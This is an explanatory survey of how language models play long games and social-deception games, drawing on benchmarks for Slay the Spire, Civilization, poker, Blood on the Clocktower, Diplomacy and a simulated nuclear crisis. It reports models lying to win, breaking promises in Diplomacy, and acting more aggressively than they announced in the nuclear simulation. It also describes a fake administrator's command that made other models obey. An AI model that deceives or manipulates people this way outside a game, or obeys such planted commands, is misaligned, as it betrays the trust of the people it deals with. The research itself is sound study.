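A player who reads every position correctly can still lose a long game by choosing badly a few times. If each decision is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability of making n decisions without an error is pⁿ. For 300 decisions, the probability of making no errors is about 5% if p is 99%, and about 74% if p is 99.9%.

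Few games require perfect play, so a system that makes mistakes can still do well in a long game if it repairs them. Suppose a player errs once in every 100 decisions but notices nine out of ten errors in time to repair them. Only one decision in 1,000 then does lasting damage, so the player avoids lasting damage in 74% of 300-decision games, compared with 5% if it repaired no errors. Making one-tenth as many errors would help just as much. How much a player can repair depends on the game and the mistake. A Civilization player who researches the wrong technology loses a few turns, but one who leaves the capital undefended may lose everything.

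Errors aren't independent, either. A model that misunderstands a rule will probably get it wrong every time it matters, so its errors cluster in some games rather than spreading evenly across all of them. A language model also rereads its own notes, so if it wrongly writes that a neighbour is harmless, that mistake can affect the next fifty decisions. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict how models will do in long games, and their past results are a better guide.

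### Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire, a single player climbs a tower and fights monsters with a deck of cards. Between fights, the player chooses a route, adds cards to the deck and spends gold. Damage carries over from one fight to the next, and death ends the run. In Epoch AI's SpireClimb test, language models play the game by clicking on the screen, for long stretches without help.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none.

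The game is nearly a decade old, so the models' training data probably includes a lot of advice about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. This suggests that the models' skill doesn't come only from memorized advice, although much of the advice for the original also applies to the sequel.

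Long games are hard for Astra because a single mistake among hundreds of decisions can lose the run. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing the sequel, counted 500 to 600 decisions in a typical run. If a run of the original takes 500 and every loss comes from a single fatal mistake, Astra makes one such mistake in about 25,000 decisions at the base difficulty, where it wins 98% of runs, and one in about 280 at the hardest, where it wins 17%. The best human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty, make one in about 3,100. These figures are rough, because some losses are bad luck.

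Astra probably makes many small mistakes at both difficulty settings, and the harder one leaves less room to recover from them. That is more likely than Astra becoming 90 times more careless when the difficulty goes up. In the sequel, for example, the higher levels reduce the player's gold and strengthen the enemies' attacks, and the highest adds a second final boss straight after the first. The best models can therefore now get through a long game, but they still fail when a long game also leaves little room for error.

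### How specialists handle the same game

Specialists do much better at the hardest settings. Amber Eye, an AlphaZero-style program, learned the original game from scratch on a desktop computer by playing about 13.8 million games in a month. Its developer, 8e9f, reports in *Amber Eye* that it won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters. AlphaDefect, a program for the sequel, wins about 80% of runs at the hardest level. Its developers trained a separate network for each of six characters, according to AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生*.

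| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 20% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 35% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Specialist | 90% (Amber Eye, one character) | 80% (AlphaDefect) |
| Top human players | About 85% | About 95% |

The tests may have used different characters and settings, which could explain small differences between these figures but not most of the wide gap between the language models and the specialists.

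Junpei Komiyama, who worked on AlphaDefect, told Kaneko that Slay the Spire 2 is hard because a player can't tell at the time whether a choice is good (*『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*, 2026). A card picked up in the first act may win the last fight, or it may weaken the deck enough to lose an early one. Because the result of a run doesn't reliably show whether the strategy was good, a few dozen runs teach a player little about any single choice, but a specialist AI can play millions.

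AlphaDefect's developers also rewarded it for each floor it climbed and each boss it beat, so that it didn't have to learn everything from the final result. They tuned some of these rewards by hand. For three of the characters, beating the first boss earns five times as much as it does for the others.

An AlphaZero-style specialist doesn't need to hold an explicit plan. It has learned from millions of games how the cards in a deck affect fights thirty floors away, so its value estimate for the current state already includes the long-term consequences. A language model has no such estimate for an unfamiliar game, so it has to work out a plan in words, store it, and keep following it.

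### What a model should remember

Many agents keep a growing log of the game and give the model all of it before each decision. Even while the log still fits in the model's context window, it comes to take a lot of computation to process, and the facts relevant to the current decision get harder to find among hundreds of others.

Cheng and colleagues built an agent without a growing log. For each decision in Slay the Spire 2, their software writes a new prompt from up to five parts:

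1. Fixed instructions.
2. The current situation and the legal actions.
3. The rules for the cards and enemies involved.
4. Summaries of earlier runs.
5. Strategic advice for situations of this kind, from what they call a skill library.

The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore sees about 5,000 tokens of game information at each strategic decision, however long the run has lasted.

At the lowest difficulty, the agent won three of ten runs with neither summaries nor skills. It won four of ten with fuller instructions and six of ten with the skill library. Adding summaries of earlier runs to the skills did not change the number of wins. The game's developer reports that people win 16% of runs at this level, counting all players, including beginners.

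With only ten runs per version, a gap at least as large as three wins versus six would appear in about 37% of such experiments even if the skill library had no effect. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take around 40 runs of each version.

Cheng and colleagues did not run their own agent with a growing log, so the effect of the log itself is unknown. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* credits the agent's wins to replacing growing logs with structured memory, but neither version in the comparison between three wins and six had a growing log. The evidence against growing logs comes from two agents by other developers, which also used Gemini 3.1 Pro and each lost all five runs. Their prompts grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 within a run. But one of them often sent the game invalid commands, and both called the model once for every action, whereas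 Cheng and colleagues' agent can carry out several actions after one call.

The advice also didn't transfer well between models. Cheng and colleagues gave the skills and summaries from Gemini's runs to two other models. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five runs.

Newer models can organise their own memory. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game famous for how easily players die by forgetting one detail, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language model. Kenny had spent months trying to design the right harness by hand, but Astra wrote the winning one itself and kept its notes in files instead of one long conversation. Astra could also consult the game's source code, and it died in its first two attempts,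 so the win doesn't show that it can win reliably. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot* reports that in the same month Astra repeatedly beat the card game Balatro on its hardest combination of settings, using Python for the calculations, though it still made some odd blunders.

These games have random events and computer-controlled monsters, but nobody in them is pursuing a plan of their own over hundreds of turns.

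### Eight players in Civilization V

In the strategy game Civilization, rival players each lead a people from the first settlement to the space age and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. A player who concentrates on one route also has to watch whether a rival is about to win by another.

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which neither language models nor agents trained by reinforcement learning made much progress in full games when they had to direct units themselves. CivBench uses a fan-made version of Civilization V in which volunteers have improved the computer player for more than a decade. The language model therefore replaces only the computer player's strategy module, which sets priorities, and the existing tactical code still moves units and runs cities.

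On each turn, the language model receives a written report on every player's progress towards victory, the state of its cities and army, and recent events. It then chooses which kind of victory to pursue, what to research and which policies to adopt. It also sets 34 weights, such as how aggressively to fight or how eagerly to found new cities, and can adjust its attitude to each rival from −100 to 100. The tactical code makes the remaining decisions.

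Chen and colleagues ran 307 games with seven language models. Each game had eight players, usually a mixture of language models and the built-in module. A game can last hundreds of turns but has only one winner, so counting wins would give little information about the other seven players. They therefore trained a network to estimate every player's chance of winning on each turn, based on how the player compared with its rivals in areas such as technology, cities and culture. Given one turn from an eventual winner and one from a loser, the network gives the winner the higher chance about 86% of the time. The game's own score ranks the winner higher about 83% of the time, and it is especially poor at predicting victories other than conquest.

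The estimates become a rating in three steps. First, the software averages a player's chances over the game, giving later turns more weight. For example, chances of 10% in the first third of a game, 20% in the second and 60% in the last give a weighted average of about 41%, compared with an unweighted average of 30%. Then the software divides this by the strongest player's average in that game. If that player averaged 50%, the standing is 0.82. Finally, a statistical model turns the standings from all the games into Elo ratings, with the built-in module set at 1500.

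Chen and colleagues also tested each language model with a helper, a weaker model that condensed the detailed parts of the report into briefings on the military, the economy and diplomacy. The table shows the three models for which the helper made the most notable difference.

| Strategist | Full report | With helper |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
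| Built-in strategy module | 1500 | – |
| Built-in module, mostly disabled | 1339 | – |

The best version of each of these models and MiniMax M2.5 with the helper (1491) were statistically indistinguishable from the built-in module. Every language model did better than the disabled version of the module, which keeps its strategic settings at their defaults and picks technologies and policies at random.

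The full and disabled modules use the same tactical code, so the 161-point gap between them measures the value of strategy. The full module should finish ahead of the disabled one about 72% of the time. With little prompting and no practice, the best language models therefore provided about as much strategic value as rules that experts had refined for years. But no people played, so the ratings don't measure how the models compare with a good human player. The ratings also depend on a network that evaluates each turn separately, and Chen and colleagues found that it made little use of military strength, so it may undervalue a player preparing a successful war.

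### Late changes of plan

CivBench also recorded when the models changed the kind of victory they were pursuing. Most changed two to six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in module. The models usually changed when their estimated chance of winning was already well below 12.5%, an equal share among eight players.

This looks like a habit of waiting until a plan has failed before replacing it. But the low percentages exaggerate the pattern, because most of the other players fall below 12.5% once one player takes a clear lead, whether or not they change plans. Changing plans often isn't necessarily better, since a player who keeps switching may never finish anything. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked initiative or were sensibly persistent.

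Other results suggest that the models chose goals partly from habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a science victory, or 78% with the helper. When both versions were in the same game, they often competed for the same goal and reduced each other's chances. MiniMax M2.5 with the full report most often pursued culture, although it did best in the games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. There were only 15 such games, and it may have chosen diplomacy when it was already doing well.

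All the models in CivBench date from before April 2026, and newer ones may do better. Models became much better at Slay the Spire within six months, but that doesn't show they have also become better at judging when a rival makes their plan obsolete.

### The agent that didn't notice France

*CivBench* gives the model a report every turn. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (June 2026), a developer who builds AI for governments describes connecting language models to Civilization VI through 76 tools. The agent had to call these tools to get information about the game. One returned a four-line summary of the agent's own position, and another listed its units and any enemies nearby.

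In one game, the agent had the best trade network on the map, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach, but French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent recognised the threat, no peaceful response could stop it, and the tools it had built to respond failed. On turn 305, it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, but by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

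The developer calls this kind of blindness the "sensorium effect". A person playing the game sees movement on the map and notifications without looking for them, while the agent has to decide to check each thing. In another game, the agent built a strong lead in science while France spread its religion for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

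One developer selected these striking cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But together with CivBench, they help separate two problems. The Civilization VI agent lacked information it could have requested. The CivBench models were given a report on every rival's progress and still tended to change course late, so better information would not have been enough.

### Memory, attention and execution

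Failures in long games can look alike but need different remedies. Better storage helps when a model loses information it has learned, as when a harness that preserved Astra's reasoning raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. The 500,000-token prompts in Slay the Spire 2 may have caused a similar problem, in which the relevant fact is still in the prompt but the model fails to retrieve it.

When an agent fails to track its rivals, an easy partial fix is to include their progress in every report or sound an alarm when one of them passes a threshold. The Civilization VI agent would probably have noticed French culture much earlier with such an alarm. But whoever writes the alarm has to know which threats matter, which is easy for a game people have played for years and hard for a new one. A reminder to check isn't always enough either, since the agent neglected its instructions about religion.

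Sometimes a model identifies the right action and then doesn't carry it out. Kenny chose NetHack partly because models could explain its dangers well and then walk into them. Chen and colleagues mention similar findings from other games, and they left tactics to the game's code partly for this reason. Failures of execution aren't always caused by the model. The Civilization VI agent recognised the French threat and tried to respond, but broken tools hindered it.

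A model can also make the wrong decision even when it has the right information, remembers it, and carries out the decision correctly. Examples may include the late changes of plan in CivBench and many of Astra's losses at the hardest level of Slay the Spire.

Chen and colleagues suggest reloading a saved game and comparing how models respond to the same position, which could help to tell these causes apart. Suppose researchers reload the game against France at turn 200 and give a fresh copy of the model a full report. If the copy identifies the danger that the original missed, the original's problem was probably memory or attention. If it recommends the right response but doesn't carry it out when it takes over the game, the problem is execution. If it still recommends carrying on as before, the problem is its judgement of the position.

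## Can models reason about what other players know and want?

A model can track every army on the map and still lose because it misjudges what a neighbouring player intends. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know and want *theory of mind*. In a game, it involves inferring hidden facts from how others behave, predicting how they will respond to an action, choosing an action that allows for those responses, and influencing what they believe.

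### Reading a bet

A poker hand can require all four. Suppose that in the last round of betting the pot holds $100. You think there is a 40% chance that your opponent has a strong hand, which beats yours, and a 60% chance of a weak one, which doesn't. The opponent then bets $50. From earlier hands, you estimate that they bet with 90% of their strong hands and bluff with 30% of their weak ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a strong hand after the bet:

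P(strong | bet) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67%

Odds give the same answer more quickly. A bet is three times as likely from a strong hand as from a weak one, so it triples the odds of a strong hand, from 2:3 to 2:1.

Next, you compare folding, calling and raising. Folding gains and loses nothing from here. Calling risks $50 to win $150, so it earns ⅓ × 150 − ⅔ × 50, or about $17 on average. If you raise, the opponent will probably fold the weak hands and call with the strong ones. You would then win no more than by calling when you are ahead and lose more when you are behind, so calling is the best option.

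A cautious opponent who bluffs with only 10% of weak hands has a strong hand 86% of the time when making the same bet, and calling loses about $21 on average. The inference therefore depends on knowing the opponent's habits or working out from their aims how they are likely to play.

You can also influence what your opponents believe about you. If you show the table a bluff, they will call more of your later bets, including the ones you make with strong hands.

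### The gap between belief and action

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested inference and action separately in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In each round of the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time. The model knows the payoffs and sees every past choice, but has to infer the opponent's habits. The other games were a three-player poker game with 20 cards and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word that the others are hinting at.

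Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking the models directly and by fitting *probes*, simple formulas that estimate something hidden, such as an opponent's card, from a model's internal activity just before it acts. They fitted each probe on some games and tested it on others. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five things being estimated. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method. A model can therefore work out more about its opponent than it reports when asked.

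The inference became less reliable when it needed more steps. When the prompt described how each of two types of opponent tended to play, the probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each type played differently in "blue" and "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play from what that type wanted. Accuracy was no better, and in some cases was close to guessing.

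The models also responded less well to evidence as a game went on. In the A-or-B game, Llama changed its beliefs by about the right amount early on, but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. In the two more complex games, it fell that far in only three turns.

The models fell further short in acting on their beliefs. Suppose the opponent has chosen A in six of eight rounds. If you choose A, you get 2 points when the opponent also chooses A and 8 when they choose B. If you choose B, you get 5 points when they choose A and 3 when they choose B. If the opponent keeps choosing A three-quarters of the time, A earns an average of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 points and B earns 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5, so B is better.

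The models often failed at this last comparison. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by choosing the best reply to their own internal belief. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best reply to the opponent's true habits scores 100, Llama scored 34 but would have scored about 98 if it had acted on its own belief.

A bias towards the letter A explains part of the loss. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B much less when B was best. Relabelling the options showed that the bias followed the letter and not the option's position in the list. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote a model's internal belief into its prompt, the model's choices changed and the bias shrank, but its payoffs did not consistently improve.

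The same gap appeared between the models' actions and the beliefs they stated in words, which weakens the objection that a model may not believe everything a probe can extract from it. The information the models failed to use in the A-or-B game was simple. The relevant belief is little more than a count of the opponent's past choices, and a formula that used only the raw history estimated it nearly as well as the probe did.

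The strongest current models may do better. The three models are small by today's standards, and in the A-or-B game they had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in games with two actions, though the gap reappeared with three. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on problems it had to answer without written reasoning. Astra did much better than earlier models on the multi-step ones, including the Sally-Anne test, in which the model must predict where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. But nobody in that test tries to mislead anyone, so it doesn't show how Astra handles deception.

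### Who the opponents are

Tests in complete games include whether a model can predict adaptive opponents and influence their beliefs. In most of these tests, the opponents are other language models, so a ranking shows which model is stronger but not whether any plays as well as a person.

| Game | What a player has to infer | Opponents in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | The other player's cards | Other models |
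| Small generated card games | The other player's cards | A computed equilibrium, and other models |
| Werewolf | Who the werewolves are | Other models |
| Blood on the Clocktower | Who is evil, and which information is false | Other models |
| Cattle Trade | How much money others hold | Other models and three simple programs |
| Diplomacy | Who will keep their promises | Six copies of one small model |

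*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) treats competition among models as an advantage. Its models form alliances and try to persuade one another, and only one can win. A new model can always beat the current leader, so the test never becomes too easy. But each score depends on the other entrants, so it doesn't measure ability on a fixed scale, and a model can rank first just because the others are weak.

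### Poker

GPT-5.2 led the poker ranking in Kaggle's Game Arena, and GPT-6 Astra led a later ranking by Plomecka and colleagues, which uses 100-hand matches. Such rankings need a great many matches because luck mostly decides a short match. Pluribus's margin against professionals over 10,000 hands was about twice its standard error, even after a correction for luck. Over 100 hands, the standard error would be ten times as large, or about five times the margin.

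The equilibrium strategy that Shadarevian and colleagues computed for small card games was a more demanding opponent. Five frontier models broke even against it, so they evidently play such games soundly. But full Texas hold'em is vastly larger, and none of the opponents was a poker professional.

Breaking even is weak evidence of theory of mind, because an equilibrium strategy can break even without taking account of the particular opponent. Astra kept bluffing against Llama, which called every time, but Astra had no memory of earlier deals and so couldn't have learned to stop. A test of how well a model understands its opponents has to let the model observe a flawed opponent and then measure how much of the possible profit it makes. Sobotka and colleagues did this in their A-or-B game, and Llama made about a third of the possible profit.

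### Werewolf

In Werewolf, players depend much more on what others say and how they vote. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did badly at poker, came first in Game Arena's version. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* covers an earlier six-player contest in which GPT-5 was the clear leader. It rates each model separately for different roles, which is useful because a model may be good at lying but bad at detecting lies.

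A model may still be able to win at Werewolf without much theory of mind. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) argues that when a game has one hidden side, every clue points to that side. A model trained on many stories about liars can do well by voting for whoever sounds guilty, without working out what anyone has to gain. Mittal therefore adds a Jester to the game. In the usual form of this role, the Jester wins by being voted out. A player who sounds guilty may then be a werewolf or a Jester seeking votes, so the others have to consider what that player wants.

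Sobotka and colleagues also found that good choices don't always depend on understanding the opponent well. Their larger models chose the best reply most often in the version of the A-or-B game where the probes were worst at identifying the opponent's type. The models may have reacted directly to the opponent's past choices without working out its type.

### Joint deception in Blood on the Clocktower

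Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more elaborate. Every player has a secret role with its own power. The evil players know each other and protect their leader, the Demon, who kills a player each night. The good players don't know who is on which side, and the rules can give them false information even when nobody lies. Each day, everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

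*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ranked models using 386 games, each between a good team made up of copies of one model and an evil team made up of copies of another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, the year's first flagship model, released in February. At that gap, Astra should win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6.

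In one game, Astra's evil team played against a good team of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. Its teammate, the Baron, had a power that would still help the team after his death. In a private message, the Baron called himself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the good players executed the Baron. The Undertaker, a good player who can learn an executed player's role, then confirmed that the Baron had been evil. The good team concluded that the Demon was a real Investigator, trusted it for the rest of the game, and lost.

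The Baron mentioned in his message that an Undertaker might confirm his role and so make the Demon more credible. The plan therefore depended on predicting what an honest opponent would discover and what the other players would conclude from it.

The good team treated the confirmed accusation as almost conclusive evidence that the accuser was honest. Suppose its members had started with even odds of honesty. If an evil player is a quarter as likely as an honest one to make an accusation that proves correct, those odds should have risen only to 4:1, leaving a 20% chance that the accuser was evil.

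Another evil team influenced how its opponents would interpret evidence that hadn't arrived yet. Opus 5.5 was playing evil against Opus 4.6, and the good players were about to execute the real Demon. One evil player, who would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died, joined the accusers. She proposed that if the game continued after the execution, they should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. She knew the game would continue. She also stood to gain from the proposal, because the player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint gives evil an immediate win. The Saint agreed because he expected the first execution to settle matters in his favour.

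Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Patel also considers current models limited in long-horizon strategy and reasoning. Blanco's (2026) summary of the project, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, attributes OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic to playing the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The two companies' models are almost equally good at lying.

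The format may also make cooperation look easier than it is. A copy of a model will probably understand that model's hints, but a stranger might not. For a similar reason, DORA, the self-trained Diplomacy program, did badly among players with unfamiliar habits.

The good and evil sides may not have equal chances of winning, either. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, has each pair of models play mirrored games to account for this, and it lists each model's win rate on each side.

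All 386 games behind Patel's ranking were between models, so the ranking can't show whether a gain of 430 points takes a model from poor to average play or from good to superhuman play.

### Auctions and hidden offers

In Cattle Trade, players have to combine bluffing with managing money. Four players collect sets of four animal cards over 50 to 60 turns. A player's score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets worth a total of 1,250 score 3,750, while two sets worth a total of 1,800 score 3,600.

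Players buy animals at auction or challenge each other to trades. In a trade, the challenger puts money cards face down as an offer for an opponent's animal. The opponent can accept without looking or make a hidden counter-offer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so an offer of three cards might be worth 150 coins or nothing. To judge the offer, the opponent needs to know roughly how much money the challenger has left.

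Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three programs that follow fixed rules. One program, TrackerAgent, records every card and payment it can observe and bids just above its estimate of what an opponent can afford. It ranked above six of the seven models, and a program that simply races to complete sets ranked above five. Only Gemini 3 Flash was clearly better than all three programs. It won 68% of its games against three programs, where an equal share would be 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won half of such games, but four other models each won less than 15%.

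Many of the models' mistakes were basic, such as bidding against themselves, offering more than they had, and starting trades by offering no money, which loses to any positive counter-offer. TrackerAgent used only information that the models also received, so its success shows how much the models lost by not tracking what other players could afford.

These were cheap models run at low reasoning effort, so frontier models might not make the same mistakes. A model that can write a StarCraft bot could also write a program to keep these accounts, but the model would still have to decide when an opponent with plenty of money is bluffing.

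### Promises and persuasion in Diplomacy

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and thousands of human games to negotiate in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets an ordinary language model play the full game without further training. The harness describes each unit's surroundings in text and lists the legal orders. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Models of that size scored lowest in the tests, so the ranking measures how well a model plays against six weak, identical opponents.

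OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2. A point is worth one extra supply centre, a region that players fight over. With negotiation, o3's lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be luck. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. That would be a serious weakness in a game where a player has to turn on allies to win. But each condition had 20 games, so the change in o3's lead could also be luck.

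The weaker models often ordered their units to stay where they were, one problem that had little to do with other players' intentions. With prompts that strongly encouraged attacks, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten.

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises. They used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and compare them with the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2 broke 51%, the highest. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's unit or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues think the models were breaking the promises that would have restricted them most.

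Incompetence could explain some of this pattern. A model can often keep a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing. A promise of support requires an order that exactly matches the other player's move, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. The researchers also counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The rates therefore don't distinguish deception, which requires a model to know what its ally expects, from simple mistakes in orders.

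In a test of persuasion, a model played Turkey when every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and it had one negotiation phase to improve their opinion. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little success, while lies worked 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked best, at 31%.

Every recipient was a copy of Mistral Small, another model with 24 billion parameters. A human player would ignore such a command or tell the other players about it. Turkey's best method relied on a weakness of language models rather than on understanding what the other players wanted, so a model that can influence other models may not be able to influence people.

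## Does strategy in war, diplomacy and business yield to the same methods?

In every game so far, someone has written down what the players could do and what counted as winning. Nobody does this for a war, a peace negotiation or a struggle between companies, so these belong to degree 4 of generality. Some scholars of war doubt that methods from games will ever work in war, because they think command depends on a kind of judgement that programs lack.

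### Inference to the best explanation

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that more data and computing power won't make AI fit for command, because it reasons in the wrong way. Machine learning relies on *induction*, or predicting from past observations. War also demands *abduction*, or inferring the best explanation for a surprising fact.

Suppose a retreating army leaves a bridge standing. Retreating armies usually destroy bridges, so the pursuing commander can infer by induction only that this is unusual. To decide whether to cross, the commander has to think of reasons why the bridge was left. The enemy may have run out of explosives, may want the bridge for a counterattack, or may have mined the far bank.

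Bayes' rule can rank these explanations, but it can't add one to the list. An explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If nobody has considered that the enemy's engineers have deserted, no calculation will produce that explanation. A program that plays poker or Stratego doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine every hand or arrangement an opponent could have.

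Abduction alone isn't enough either. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* quotes Hunter and Bowen's view that a commander needs several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one". They think no AI technology has that judgement.

Hunter and Bowen also point to *undecidability*. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. They cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which players can arrange the cards to work like a computer, so no program can work out the winner from every position. This is a weak argument against AI in particular, because no known method lets a person do it either. The proof rules out perfect play in every position, but it doesn't rule out good play in most of them, and people already play Magic well.

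Gary Marcus, in *Could GPT-5 revolutionize military strategy?*, objects that wars change with technology, politics, geography, climate and thousands of other variables, so nobody can simulate them perfectly. Special-purpose AI has done well at games that are easy to simulate and whose rules stay the same. A program that had practised millions of tank battles from before the spread of cheap drones would not have learned to fight a war that involves them.

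J. Mark Bishop makes the broadest claim, that computation can never produce understanding. He concludes that AI will never carry knowledge smoothly from one domain to another and will remain narrow however much engineers improve it. An article in Military Strategy Magazine presents this view to strategists without endorsing it.

### Which premises apply to language models

Marcus's examples of weak play come from an older system, GPT-4, which made illegal chess moves, played about as well as the top chess programs of 1976, and showed little grasp of rock-paper-scissors. The best models now play chess at the level of a strong club player and rarely attempt an illegal move. Bishop's prediction about transfer also looks doubtful, since frontier models played newly invented card games soundly without practice, though these were small games with written rules.

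Hunter and Bowen wrote about narrow AI and regarded general AI as science fiction. Their description of narrow AI fits the specialist systems well. AlphaZero never has to explain anything, and the belief network in Ataraxos only assigns probabilities to pieces the rules already define.

It fits language models less well. A model trained on accounts of thousands of retreats can suggest reasons for the intact bridge that nobody gave it. GPT-6 Astra also used abduction to work out the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though those games are small and tidy worlds.

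*Neocentaur*, by two teachers at the US Army War College, extends the objection to generative AI. It argues that because such models learn from existing knowledge, they are built to favour familiar recommendations when something unforeseen happens. There is some evidence for this tendency, as earlier models failed at ARC-AGI-3 partly by mistaking the games for ones they knew. But the paper also claims that generative AI can't do abduction at all, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's later results.

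Marcus's point about simulation applies to every kind of AI and to human staffs, who plan with rough models of the enemy and of their own supplies. A planner's simulator only has to be good enough to tell better plans from worse ones, but nobody has a general way to check in advance whether it is.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models explain and predict an opponent's behaviour in a setting closer to diplomacy. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources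 and a fear of a first strike.

On every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose its real action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions described in words. Payne had privately assigned each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out strategic nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

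Payne measured deception by comparing what each model announced with what it did. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70% of the time. Gemini did what it had announced in only half of all turns, so its opponents had less reason to trust it from the start.

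The win columns exclude each model's game against itself. Forecast error is the average gap between the predicted and actual action on Payne's scale.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 97 |
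| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 149 |

The scale spans nearly 1,100 points, so the forecasts were fairly good on average. But a model can predict a game's many quiet turns well and still miss the one that decides the result. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

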